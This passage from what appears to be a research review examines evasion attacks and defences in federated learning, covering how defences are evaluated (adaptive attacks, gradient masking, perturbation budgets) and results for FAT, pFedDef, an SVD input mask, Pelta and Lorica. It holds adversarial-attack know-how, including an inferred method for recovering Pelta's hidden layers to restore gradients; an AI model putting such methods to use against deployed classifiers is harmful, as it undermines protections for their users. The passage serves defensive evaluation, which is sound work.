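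The last of these exposed a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. The model must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031 with attacks aimed at several target labels.

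Passing these checks does not rule out gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks can also fail, for example against randomised ensembles of models (*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, 2024).

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, most of which already came with some kind of adaptive test, and broke all of them with existing techniques. One defence used an unusual training loss, and when they attacked that loss directly instead of cross-entropy, accuracy fell below 0.5%. Another combined four loss terms for each class, but only one had much influence on the result. They attacked that term, adjusting the attack to get past the defence's detector, and accuracy fell to 1%.

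No single method worked on all thirteen defences, and the paper concludes that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein therefore present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

Many federated defences depend on differences between clients' models, so an adaptive attacker would look for a surrogate that is less specific to one client, such as FedEM's separate components or the global model before fine-tuning. If a defence processes the input before classifying it, the attack should also compute gradients through that step.

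Xiong and colleagues tested their defence with the same four attacks they used on undefended models, all untargeted and gradient-based. One of them, BIM, closely resembles PGD, the attack that generated the defence's training examples. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack it was trained on, and that adding a nearly identical attack to the test reveals little. A targeted attack and a gradient-free attack would have made the test more convincing.

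AutoAttack needs care in a grey-box test because it was built to attack the model it is run on. FAB, one of its component attacks, stops at or just past that model's decision boundary. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests of randomised defences because small variations in the model would undo the effect of its changes to the input, and another client's model could easily differ by that much. Even so, Li and colleagues found that AutoAttack as a whole can transfer well.

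Running AutoAttack directly on the victim's model is also useful because it estimates the worst case. A grey-box attacker can do no better than the best attacker who has that model. If robust accuracy is 50% against other clients and 0% against someone with the victim's parameters, the protection depends entirely on keeping those parameters private.

### Errors that would have happened anyway

The robust accuracy figures from Kim and colleagues include mistakes that the victims' models would have made on the attacker's images anyway.

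The solution is to count only inputs that the victim's model classified correctly before the attacker altered them:

$$\text{corrected success rate} = \frac{\text{inputs right before and wrong after}}{\text{inputs right before}}$$

The transfer rate includes this condition, but it also requires the attack to have succeeded on the surrogate.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the correction can matter. Their small network, trained with federated learning, misclassified 69% of images crafted on a centralised surrogate. However, its clean accuracy was only about 75%, so it misclassified about 25% of images without any attack. If all of those stayed misclassified under attack, the attack caused errors on another 44% of images, and its corrected success rate was 44/75, or about 59%. The clients had IID data, and the difference between the two rates could be larger when the victim's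 training data has few examples of the attacker's classes.

Kim and colleagues report clean accuracy on the victims' own data but not on the attacker's, so readers can't apply this correction to their results. A new study could measure the missing accuracy by running the attacker's unaltered images through each victim's model, which takes almost no extra work.

Targeted tests need the same correction. A shop owner whose mail is mostly receipts may have a filter that puts too many messages in the receipts folder. If the filter already puts some spam there without an attack, an uncorrected test of an attack aimed at that folder would count those mistakes as successful attacks.

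The correction can also make a poor defence look good. Suppose the undefended filter gets 950 of 1,000 unaltered messages right and the defended one gets 600. Those 600 are probably the easiest to classify and the hardest to attack. It is fairer to compare the filters only on messages that both get right, and to report the drop in clean accuracy separately.

### How far the attack can move an input

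Simple arithmetic can reveal that an attack is too weak to use its budget. If PGD takes $K$ sign steps of size $\alpha$ on an input with $d$ numbers, the furthest it can move from its starting point in the $\ell_2$ norm is

$$K \alpha \sqrt{d}$$

Kim and colleagues (2023) used ten attack steps of 0.01. With these steps, the attack could use the whole budget of 4.5 on images but not on news articles, where it alters far fewer numbers. The study doesn't say how many, but BERT's two standard sizes produce 768 or 1,024.

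| Input | Numbers | Furthest the attack can move |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.5 |
| CelebA image, 50 by 50 in colour | 7,500 | 8.7 |
| News article, smaller BERT | 768 | 2.8 |
| News article, larger BERT | 1,024 | 3.2 |

On the articles, the real limit was therefore 2.8 or 3.2, below the stated budget of 4.5. FedEM's robust accuracy of 0.26 on this task would probably be lower against an attack that used the full budget. A defence tested with the same settings would look stronger than it is.

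This calculation relies on the published formula, which takes the sign of the gradient. Researchers normally use sign steps with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. With an $\ell_2$ budget, they more often scale the gradient to length one before multiplying by the step size. Ten such steps of 0.01 would move any input by at most 0.1, or about 2% of the budget. Researchers therefore need to report the type of step as well as its size.

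An attack that can reach the edge of the budget may still search badly. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the original attack stopped too early. The version of PGD in AutoAttack adjusts its step size during the search. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss so far has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best input it has found.

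The size of the budget matters as much as whether the attack uses it. The usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues use 4.5, which is nine times the usual budget if their pixels are on the same scale. They don't state their scale, and image classifiers often divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which is roughly 0.2 for CIFAR-10. If theirs does, 4.5 corresponds to about 0.9 on the original scale, still nearly twice the usual budget. Spread evenly over the image, that changes each value by about 4 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 21 if the pixels were not rescaled.

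With a very large budget, every defence may score close to zero, so a good one can't be told from a bad one. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the budget and extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. Results are easier to compare if the budget is in the original pixel units.

### Averages hide the worst-off victims

The table gives made-up robust accuracies for a spam filter with three clients.

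| Attacker | Victim: dentist | Victim: student | Victim: shop owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | – | 70% | 90% |
| Student | 80% | – | 85% |
| Shop owner | 10% | 75% | – |

The average is 68%, but the dentist's filter catches only 10% of the messages that the shop owner alters. The average matters to an attacker who mails everyone, but one who wants to reach the dentist cares only about the first column, and would join the federation as a client like the shop owner if they could.

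With non-IID data, some pairs of clients have much more similar models than others, so large differences in protection are likely. Xiong and colleagues give one robust accuracy per attack for each combination of dataset and network, so readers can't tell whether the defence protects every client or only most of them. Kim and colleagues include standard deviations across clients in their CIFAR-100 results, which helps, but readers still can't tell whether one client has almost no protection or several are slightly below average.

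The lowest figure in a large test needs checking because it may be partly due to chance. Suppose every pair has a true robust accuracy of 60% and the researcher tests each with 100 inputs. Individual results will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the lowest of 1,560 could easily be around 44%. Testing the worst pairs again with new inputs helps show which victims are really exposed and which were just unlucky in the first test.

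### A checklist for reporting results

Reporting clean and robust accuracy together is already standard, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which also notes that robustness results are sensitive to the attack's settings. Researchers still use Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Its creators warn that a useless defence could pass every item, so a checklist cannot replace thinking about how to break the defence. For attacks between clients, a report should include:

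- **Attacker:** their goal, surrogate and data, and whether they can query the victim or send several versions of an input.
- **Pairs:** how many attacker–victim pairs the researcher tested and how they chose them.
- **Ordinary performance:** clean accuracy with and without the defence, on both the victims' and the attackers' inputs, and the share of ordinary inputs that the defence refuses to classify.
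- **Both goals:** untargeted robust accuracy, targeted success and the rule for choosing targets, with success rates corrected for the victim's existing errors.
- **Settings:** the norm, budget, input scale, number of steps, and step size and type.
- **Stronger attacks:** results from an undefended surrogate, a search without gradients, an adaptive attack and an attacker who has the victim's model.
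- **Spread:** the average, the worst-off tenth of victims and the single worst victim, with the lowest results tested again on new inputs.

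## How the proposed defences perform

Most proposed defences against evasion in federated learning train the clients' models on attacked inputs. Some also keep the models different from one another, so that an attack on one client's model transfers less well to another's. Pelta instead uses secure hardware to hide part of the model from the client that runs it.

### Federated adversarial training

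Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss small on the training data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst change the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The maximisation inside the brackets is an untargeted attack, and the minimisation outside is ordinary training on the resulting examples. Suppose one spam filter has a loss of 0.1 on a message and 3.0 on the worst five-word edit of it, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.6. Adversarial training selects the second filter because its worst-case loss is lower, even though ordinary training would select the first for its lower loss on the unaltered message. This is why adversarial training often reduces clean accuracy.

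Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for a large neural network, so developers use PGD to approximate it. In federated adversarial training (FAT), which Zizzo and colleagues introduced in 2020, the clients do this work themselves. Kim and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. The server sends the clients the current model, as in FedAvg.
2. Every $Q$ rounds, each client alters a share $G$ of its training examples with $K$ steps of PGD on its current model. The labels stay correct.
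3. The client trains on the mixture of altered and unaltered examples.
4. The server averages the returned models.

In the 2022 version of their study, $G$ was 15% on CIFAR-10, and both $K$ and $Q$ were 10. A PGD step takes about as much computation as a training step on the same example, so each refresh takes roughly as much as $0.15 \times 10 = 1.5$ training passes through the client's data. With one refresh every ten rounds, this adds about 15% to the work of a client that makes one pass per round. Refreshing every round would add 150%.

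FAT works much better against external attackers than against other clients. In the 2023 version, FAT models correctly classified 77% of the images altered by an external attacker, but only 30% of those altered by another client. As with undefended FedAvg, another client has an exact copy of the victim's model, which an external attacker lacks.

Adversarial training can also weaken privacy. Queyrut and colleagues warn that a malicious server may be able to reconstruct a client's attacked examples from the updates the client sends. The reconstruction works best when the model gives the correct label a low probability, as it usually does for attacked examples.

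### Adding personalisation

Kim and colleagues' own defence, pFedDef, applies adversarial training to FedEM instead of FedAvg, so that each shared component learns to withstand attacks. In the 2023 version, pFedDef's robust accuracy was 0.48 against other clients, 18 percentage points higher than FAT's, and 0.62 against outsiders, 15 points lower than FAT's.

In their survey, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend pFedDef against evasion and say it improves robustness by 60%. That is a relative increase, from 0.30 to 0.48, and pFedDef clients still misclassified more than half of the images that other clients altered.

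The 2022 version, which used different settings, covers three datasets.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Clean | Attacked by another client | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FAT | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| | pFedDef | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| | Each client alone | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | FAT | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | pFedDef | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| | Each client alone | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
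| CelebA | FAT | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| | Each client alone | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Compared with undefended FedEM, pFedDef lost 10 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CelebA. On CIFAR-100 it lost nothing.

On CelebA, clients that did adversarial training in isolation were almost exactly as robust to each other's attacks as pFedDef clients, but they misclassified 42% of ordinary photographs, compared with 22% for pFedDef. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered isolated clients' robust accuracy against each other from 0.38 to 0.30 and their clean accuracy from 0.52 to 0.46. A single client probably has too few images to learn both to classify them and to resist attacks.

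In the 2023 version, FAT clients also became as robust to one another's attacks as pFedDef clients when given enough local fine-tuning. This suggests that much of pFedDef's advantage comes from clients having different models. A client can also get a different model by training a little longer on its own data, though it risks overfitting.

An attacker who knew how pFedDef works would use the shared components directly, since every client has them. Kim and colleagues tested a similar attack, in which colluding clients averaged perturbations from single components. pFedDef was far more robust to it than undefended FedEM.

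This test was probably too easy, because averaging can shrink a perturbation. If three perturbations of length 4 are at right angles, their average has length $4/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.3$, a little over half the budget. A stronger attacker would run PGD on the combined loss of all three components and use the whole budget. Another weakness, in the main tests, is that Kim and colleagues used the same PGD attack to train and test the defence.

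An operator who uses pFedDef also can't rely on many of the defences against poisoning. These replace the server's plain average with one that ignores extreme updates, and they don't necessarily work when the server has several components to average. In one experiment, 10 of 40 clients scrambled their training labels, and pFedDef and FAT both limited the damage. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that pFedDef is fragile when malicious clients send very large random updates.

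### Sharing the work between rich and poor clients

Some phones have too little battery or processing power to generate adversarial examples. pFedDef lets better-equipped clients generate more to compensate, and it favours clients whose data resemble the weak client's.

Let $R_k$ be the largest share of its data that client $k$ can afford to attack, and $F_k$ the share it actually attacks. Client $k$ has $n_k$ examples and gives component $m$ the weight $\pi_{km}$. The aim is for each component to see the intended share $G$ of attacked examples:

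$$\min_{F}\; \sum_{m} \left\lvert \sum_{k} (F_k - G)\, n_k\, \pi_{km} \right\rvert \quad \text{with } F_k \le R_k$$

Kim and colleagues' printed formula has an inconsistent index in its second term, so this version follows the aim they describe in words.

Suppose three people with 1,000 messages each train a filter with two components, and the intended share is 20%.

| Client | Messages of kind 1 | Messages of kind 2 | Largest share it can attack |
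|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 800 | 200 | 0% |
| Dentist | 800 | 200 | 70% |
| Shop owner | 200 | 800 | 70% |

The federation needs 360 attacked messages of kind 1 and 240 of kind 2. If the dentist and the shop owner each attack 20% of their mail, they produce 200 of each kind, which leaves gaps of 160 and 40. The dentist can fill both gaps exactly by attacking 40% instead, because the dentist's mail has the same mix as the student's. If the shop owner attacked 25% instead, that would fill the gap for kind 2 but leave kind 1 short by 150, and any further increase would produce mostly surplus messages of kind 2.

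pFedDef finds a reasonable solution by trial. Every client starts at $G$, or at its limit if that is lower. The algorithm then picks clients that have reached $G$ and raises each one's share in small steps until the client reaches its limit or the total mismatch stops shrinking.

In the experiments, some clients could attack up to 70% of their data and the rest could attack none. Sharing the work made the models more robust, especially when few clients had the resources, and clean accuracy hardly changed. But whoever runs the calculation needs every client's private weights, so a server that collects them becomes a useful target for an attacker.

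### Targeted and untargeted attacks on pFedDef

The results so far all come from untargeted attacks. Kim and colleagues also tested pFedDef against targeted attacks in their supplement, where they varied three training settings on CIFAR-10:

- **Share of attacked data ($G$):** A larger share made the models more robust to both kinds of attack and gradually lowered clean accuracy. Beyond 30%, little changed.
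- **PGD steps ($K$):** More steps had the same effects, with little change beyond five.
- **Rounds between refreshes ($Q$):** Less frequent refreshes raised clean accuracy. Robustness to both kinds of attack rose at first, then fell.

Kim and colleagues explain the third result by the pace of training. If clients replace their attacked examples too often, the examples change faster than the network can learn from them. Waiting too long presumably leaves the examples out of date, because the clients crafted them on an earlier version of the model.

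The limit of five steps may be specific to this experiment. With the 2022 version's step size of 0.05, one sign step on a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 2.8, so two steps in the same direction exceed the budget of 4. An attack with smaller steps would need more of them to reach the budget, and training might then benefit from a higher $K$.

It makes sense that both kinds of robustness rose together, because pFedDef trains on untargeted attacks, which are the stricter test. The change in the gap between the two success rates would be more useful, because it would show whether the defence reduces the attacker's control over the label faster than it prevents errors. The supplement describes the targeted attacks only as aiming at a specific label, so readers can't tell whether the targets were easy or hard to reach.

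### A mask on the input

Xiong and colleagues add a filter to adversarial training that tries to remove the attack from an image before the network sees it. The filter uses singular value decomposition, which writes an image $x$ as a sum of simple patterns:

$$x = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each pattern combines one profile down the image, $u_i$, with one across it, $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's strength. Strong patterns tend to hold the broad shapes, while weak ones hold fine detail and noise. The defence multiplies each strength by a number $m_i$ that the client learns during training:

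$$x_{\text{masked}} = \sum_i m_i\, \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

A mask of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 changes an image with strengths of 10, 3 and 0.5 into one with strengths of 10, 2.7 and 0.1, which the network then receives. For a CIFAR-10 image, the mask needs only 32 numbers per colour channel. Each client trains its mask and network together, giving equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and the loss on images altered with PGD. The server averages the networks but, in the published algorithm, not the masks.

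The table compares this defence with FAT under the same four attacks that reduced undefended clients' robust accuracy to below 1%. Robust accuracy here is the lowest accuracy under any of the four.

| Data | Network | FAT: clean | FAT: robust | With mask: clean | With mask: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | VGG11 | 93.53% | 78.01% | 92.62% | 79.87% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | WideResNet | 85.97% | 78.22% | 86.40% | 82.50% |
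| CIFAR-10, non-IID | VGG11 | 86.14% | 45.14% | 83.56% | 49.89% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | WideResNet | 74.50% | 45.68% | 77.49% | 54.11% |
| SVHN, IID | VGG11 | 95.69% | 42.93% | 95.67% | 45.55% |
| SVHN, IID | WideResNet | 95.69% | 54.90% | 95.50% | 56.48% |
| SVHN, non-IID | VGG11 | 93.56% | 27.38% | 94.05% | 28.48% |
| SVHN, non-IID | WideResNet | 90.75% | 23.22% | 92.00% | 24.99% |

The mask improved on FAT in every comparison. For individual attacks, the gains ranged from 1.1 percentage points (VGG11 on non-IID SVHN) to 9.3 (WideResNet on non-IID CIFAR-10). The results tables don't report variation between training runs, so some of the smallest gains could be due to chance.

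Whether the data was IID or non-IID mattered far more than the choice of defence. FAT's robust accuracy was 16 to 33 percentage points lower on non-IID data than on IID data, while its clean accuracy was only 2 to 11 points lower. On non-IID SVHN, both defences failed on about three quarters of the attacked images.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite for FAT, whose robustness against other clients fell as the data became more IID. The two studies used different networks, attacks and ways of dividing the data. In Xiong and colleagues' study, clients also made more local passes per round when the data were non-IID, which could itself have affected robustness.

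Xiong and colleagues use their theorem on transfer to explain the mask. They argue that the mask weakens patterns that attacks exploit, which lowers the largest gradient in their bound on the gap between the two clients' losses. The mask may still work, but the theorem doesn't explain why, for two reasons. First, the gradient in the bound is with respect to the network's parameters, while an attacker follows the gradient with respect to the input. Second, by their own definition, a smaller gap between the losses means that an attack transfers *better*.

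The paper reports no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the mask could confine their changes to the strong patterns, which the mask must let through for the network to recognise anything. They could also try several masks on their own copy of the network and look for a change that works with all of them, since the victim's mask may differ from theirs.

The attacker would also have to handle gradients carefully. When two singular values are almost equal, the patterns $u_i$ and $v_i$ can change abruptly with the image, so the gradient through the decomposition can become huge and unreliable. BIM, the simplest of the four attacks, was often the least effective. On IID SVHN with VGG11, the masked model had a robust accuracy of 62% under BIM, compared with 46% under the attack that randomly resizes the image. Misleading gradients could explain this, as could differences between the defended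 clients' models. However, BIM also did relatively badly against FAT, so the mask can't be the only cause.

### Hiding gradients in secure hardware

Pelta (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023), described earlier, keeps a network's first layers in a protected area of the processor. It leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but an attacker cannot apply the chain rule through the protected layers, and so can follow the gradient back only as far as the first visible layer.

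Secure memory on phones may be limited to 30 MB, while large transformer models often take up more than 500 MB. In tests by Queyrut and colleagues, hiding 1.34% of the largest vision transformer took about 15 MB, and hiding less than 0.01% of BiT-M-R101x3, a convolutional network, took 65 KB.

The evaluation of Pelta used 1,000 images that each model classified correctly and compared attacks with and without the defence. All the attacks were untargeted, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.031. The table gives robust accuracy without Pelta, then with it.

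| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 (transformer) | ResNet-56 | BiT-M-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 57.2% → 99.3% | 23.9% → 75.6% | 84.8% → 90.9% |
| PGD | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0.0% → 81.3% | 0.0% → 74.1% |
| PGD with momentum | 6.2% → 98.7% | 0.0% → 95.9% | 0.0% → 83.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.0% → 99.1% | 0.0% → 95.2% | 0.0% → 98.0% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 0.0% → 90.6% | 0.0% → 57.1% | 0.0% → 57.3% |

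The sixth attack, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack, combines gradients from a transformer and a convolutional network. It was tested on a pair of such models, with one chosen at random for each image. Robust accuracy was 27.2% without Pelta. When Pelta protected both models, accuracy was 98.8%, about the same as under random noise. When it protected only one, accuracy was just under 50%, because the attack then concentrated on the other.

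These figures are much higher than adversarial training achieves, with no loss of clean accuracy. But Pelta is designed to mask gradients, so the adversarial inputs still exist.

Queyrut and colleagues discuss the obvious objection that an attacker could use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In this attack, the attacker replaces the part of the model they can't differentiate with a similar function that they can, and uses its gradient instead. Queyrut and colleagues reply that the attacker has limited time before the server sends out a new model. They also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the hidden parameters and would have to train the replacement. Training gets harder as the hidden part grows, and they suggest it could eventually take as much computing power as the federation has.

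The reply is weak for an attack on a finished model, because the model may stay in use for months. It also assumes that much of the model is hidden, but Pelta hides very little. In the tests, the attacker used an untrained, random replacement for the hidden part to scale the visible gradient back up to the size of the image. Even this crude method, combined with the automatic step size, fooled ResNet-56 on 43% of the images.

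A better attack may be easy. Queyrut and colleagues explain that the device must move the output of the last protected layer out of secure memory to run the remaining layers. An attacker who can read the device's ordinary memory could then see both the input and the output of the protected layers.

In the vision transformers, the hidden part only cuts the image into patches, multiplies each patch by the same matrix and adds fixed numbers that depend on the patch's position. A patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels has 768 values, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, so for each output number the attacker has to find 768 matrix entries and 196 position values, or 964 unknowns. Five suitably varied images give 980 equations, enough to solve for all of them. The attacker would then have the missing derivative and could run ordinary PGD. This is an inference from the published design,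 and Queyrut and colleagues did not test such an attack.

They acknowledge that many developers start from the same public models, so an attacker could use a public model's first layers as a guess at the hidden ones. The developer can prevent this by training new first layers.

Queyrut and colleagues concede that Pelta provides no defence against black-box attacks, which never use the model's gradients. This is a serious limitation in a federation, because a client can run its own copy of the model as often as it likes and search for adversarial inputs by trial and error without sending the victim anything suspicious. It can also train a separate surrogate model on its own data. They present Pelta as a supplement to other defences and plan to test it in combination with them.

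### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Newer defences often start from a large pre-trained model. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original parameters frozen and has clients train small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a medium-sized vision transformer, this reduces the number of trained parameters from about 85 million to one million, which makes adversarial training feasible on weaker devices.

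In Lorica's first phase, clients do adversarial training together. They share the added matrices, but each keeps its own final classification layer, much as in FedRep. The server groups clients with similar updates and sends each group its own version of the matrices. In the second phase, each client trains a few layers that have little effect on robustness, using ordinary data to recover clean accuracy.

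Qi and colleagues tested Lorica with 15 clients against a white-box attacker that has the client's finished model and a grey-box attacker that has only the public pre-trained model. The grey-box attacker uses PAP, an attack that creates one perturbation for many images. They don't describe a test in which one client uses its own fine-tuned model to attack another. Such a client would know much more than their grey-box attacker, since it would have the shared matrices and lack only the victim's final layer and second-phase changes.

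The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Sylva is an earlier version of Lorica, and SparseFool changes only a few pixels.

| Defence | Clean | One step | PGD | SparseFool | PAP (grey-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with PGD training | 39.25% | 45.89% | 42.50% | 48.02% | 44.12% |
| Sylva | 59.03% | 52.88% | 55.03% | 52.68% | 51.89% |
| Lorica | 60.83% | 54.26% | 57.52% | 54.05% | 53.18% |

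Lorica did best in every column, but these figures should be read with caution. The FedAvg model appears to be more accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, it scored 12.45% on ordinary images and more than 25% under every attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack should never make a model more accurate. Either the columns cover different images or the attacks were faulty.

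Lorica's own results show two of the warning signs of gradient masking. A single-step gradient attack did more damage than multi-step PGD, and so did the grey-box attack, although its attacker knew far less. Unequal perturbation budgets could also explain these results. Testing the defence with AutoAttack would be a useful check.

Lorica's clean accuracy was also low. It classified 60.83% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 98.5% for Queyrut and colleagues' undefended vision transformer of the same size. That transformer was not trained in a federation, so adversarial training may account for only part of the difference, but few users would accept such a large loss. Qi and colleagues' default data split was also only mildly skewed. With a Dirichlet parameter of 10 and ten classes, a class typically makes up 7% to 13% of a client's data. They also tested more skewed splits,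 in which every method did worse and Lorica kept its lead.

Kim and colleagues found that more than five PGD steps bring little benefit. When Qi and colleagues raised the strength of the PGD attack in training from 5 to 15, robust accuracy rose from 54.59% to 59.12%, and clean accuracy fell from 61.83% to 57.37%. If strength means the number of steps, the best number depends on the model and the step size.

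The attacks on Lorica appear to have been untargeted. Qi and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that maximises the model's loss, and they report accuracy rather than how often an attack produces a chosen label. Robustness to targeted attacks has not been measured for Lorica, Pelta or Xiong and colleagues' mask.

A certified defence would avoid many of these testing problems because it comes with a proof that no change within a given budget can alter the model's prediction for a particular input. The proof covers internal and external attackers, and targeted and untargeted attacks, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the change. Kim and colleagues mention a 2021 approach of this kind for federated learning, which uses randomised smoothing.

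*Robust Federated Inference* (2025) tests a certified defence called randomised ablation against a different threat. Several clients classify the same input and a server combines their answers, but some clients send false ones. The defence repeatedly discards a few clients at random and combines the remaining answers, which limits the influence of any single client. With 4 malicious clients out of 17 on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 44.5% to 49.1%. Most certified defences can't be applied directly to this setting because they measure an attack by the size of the change to the input, and these attackers change their answers instead.
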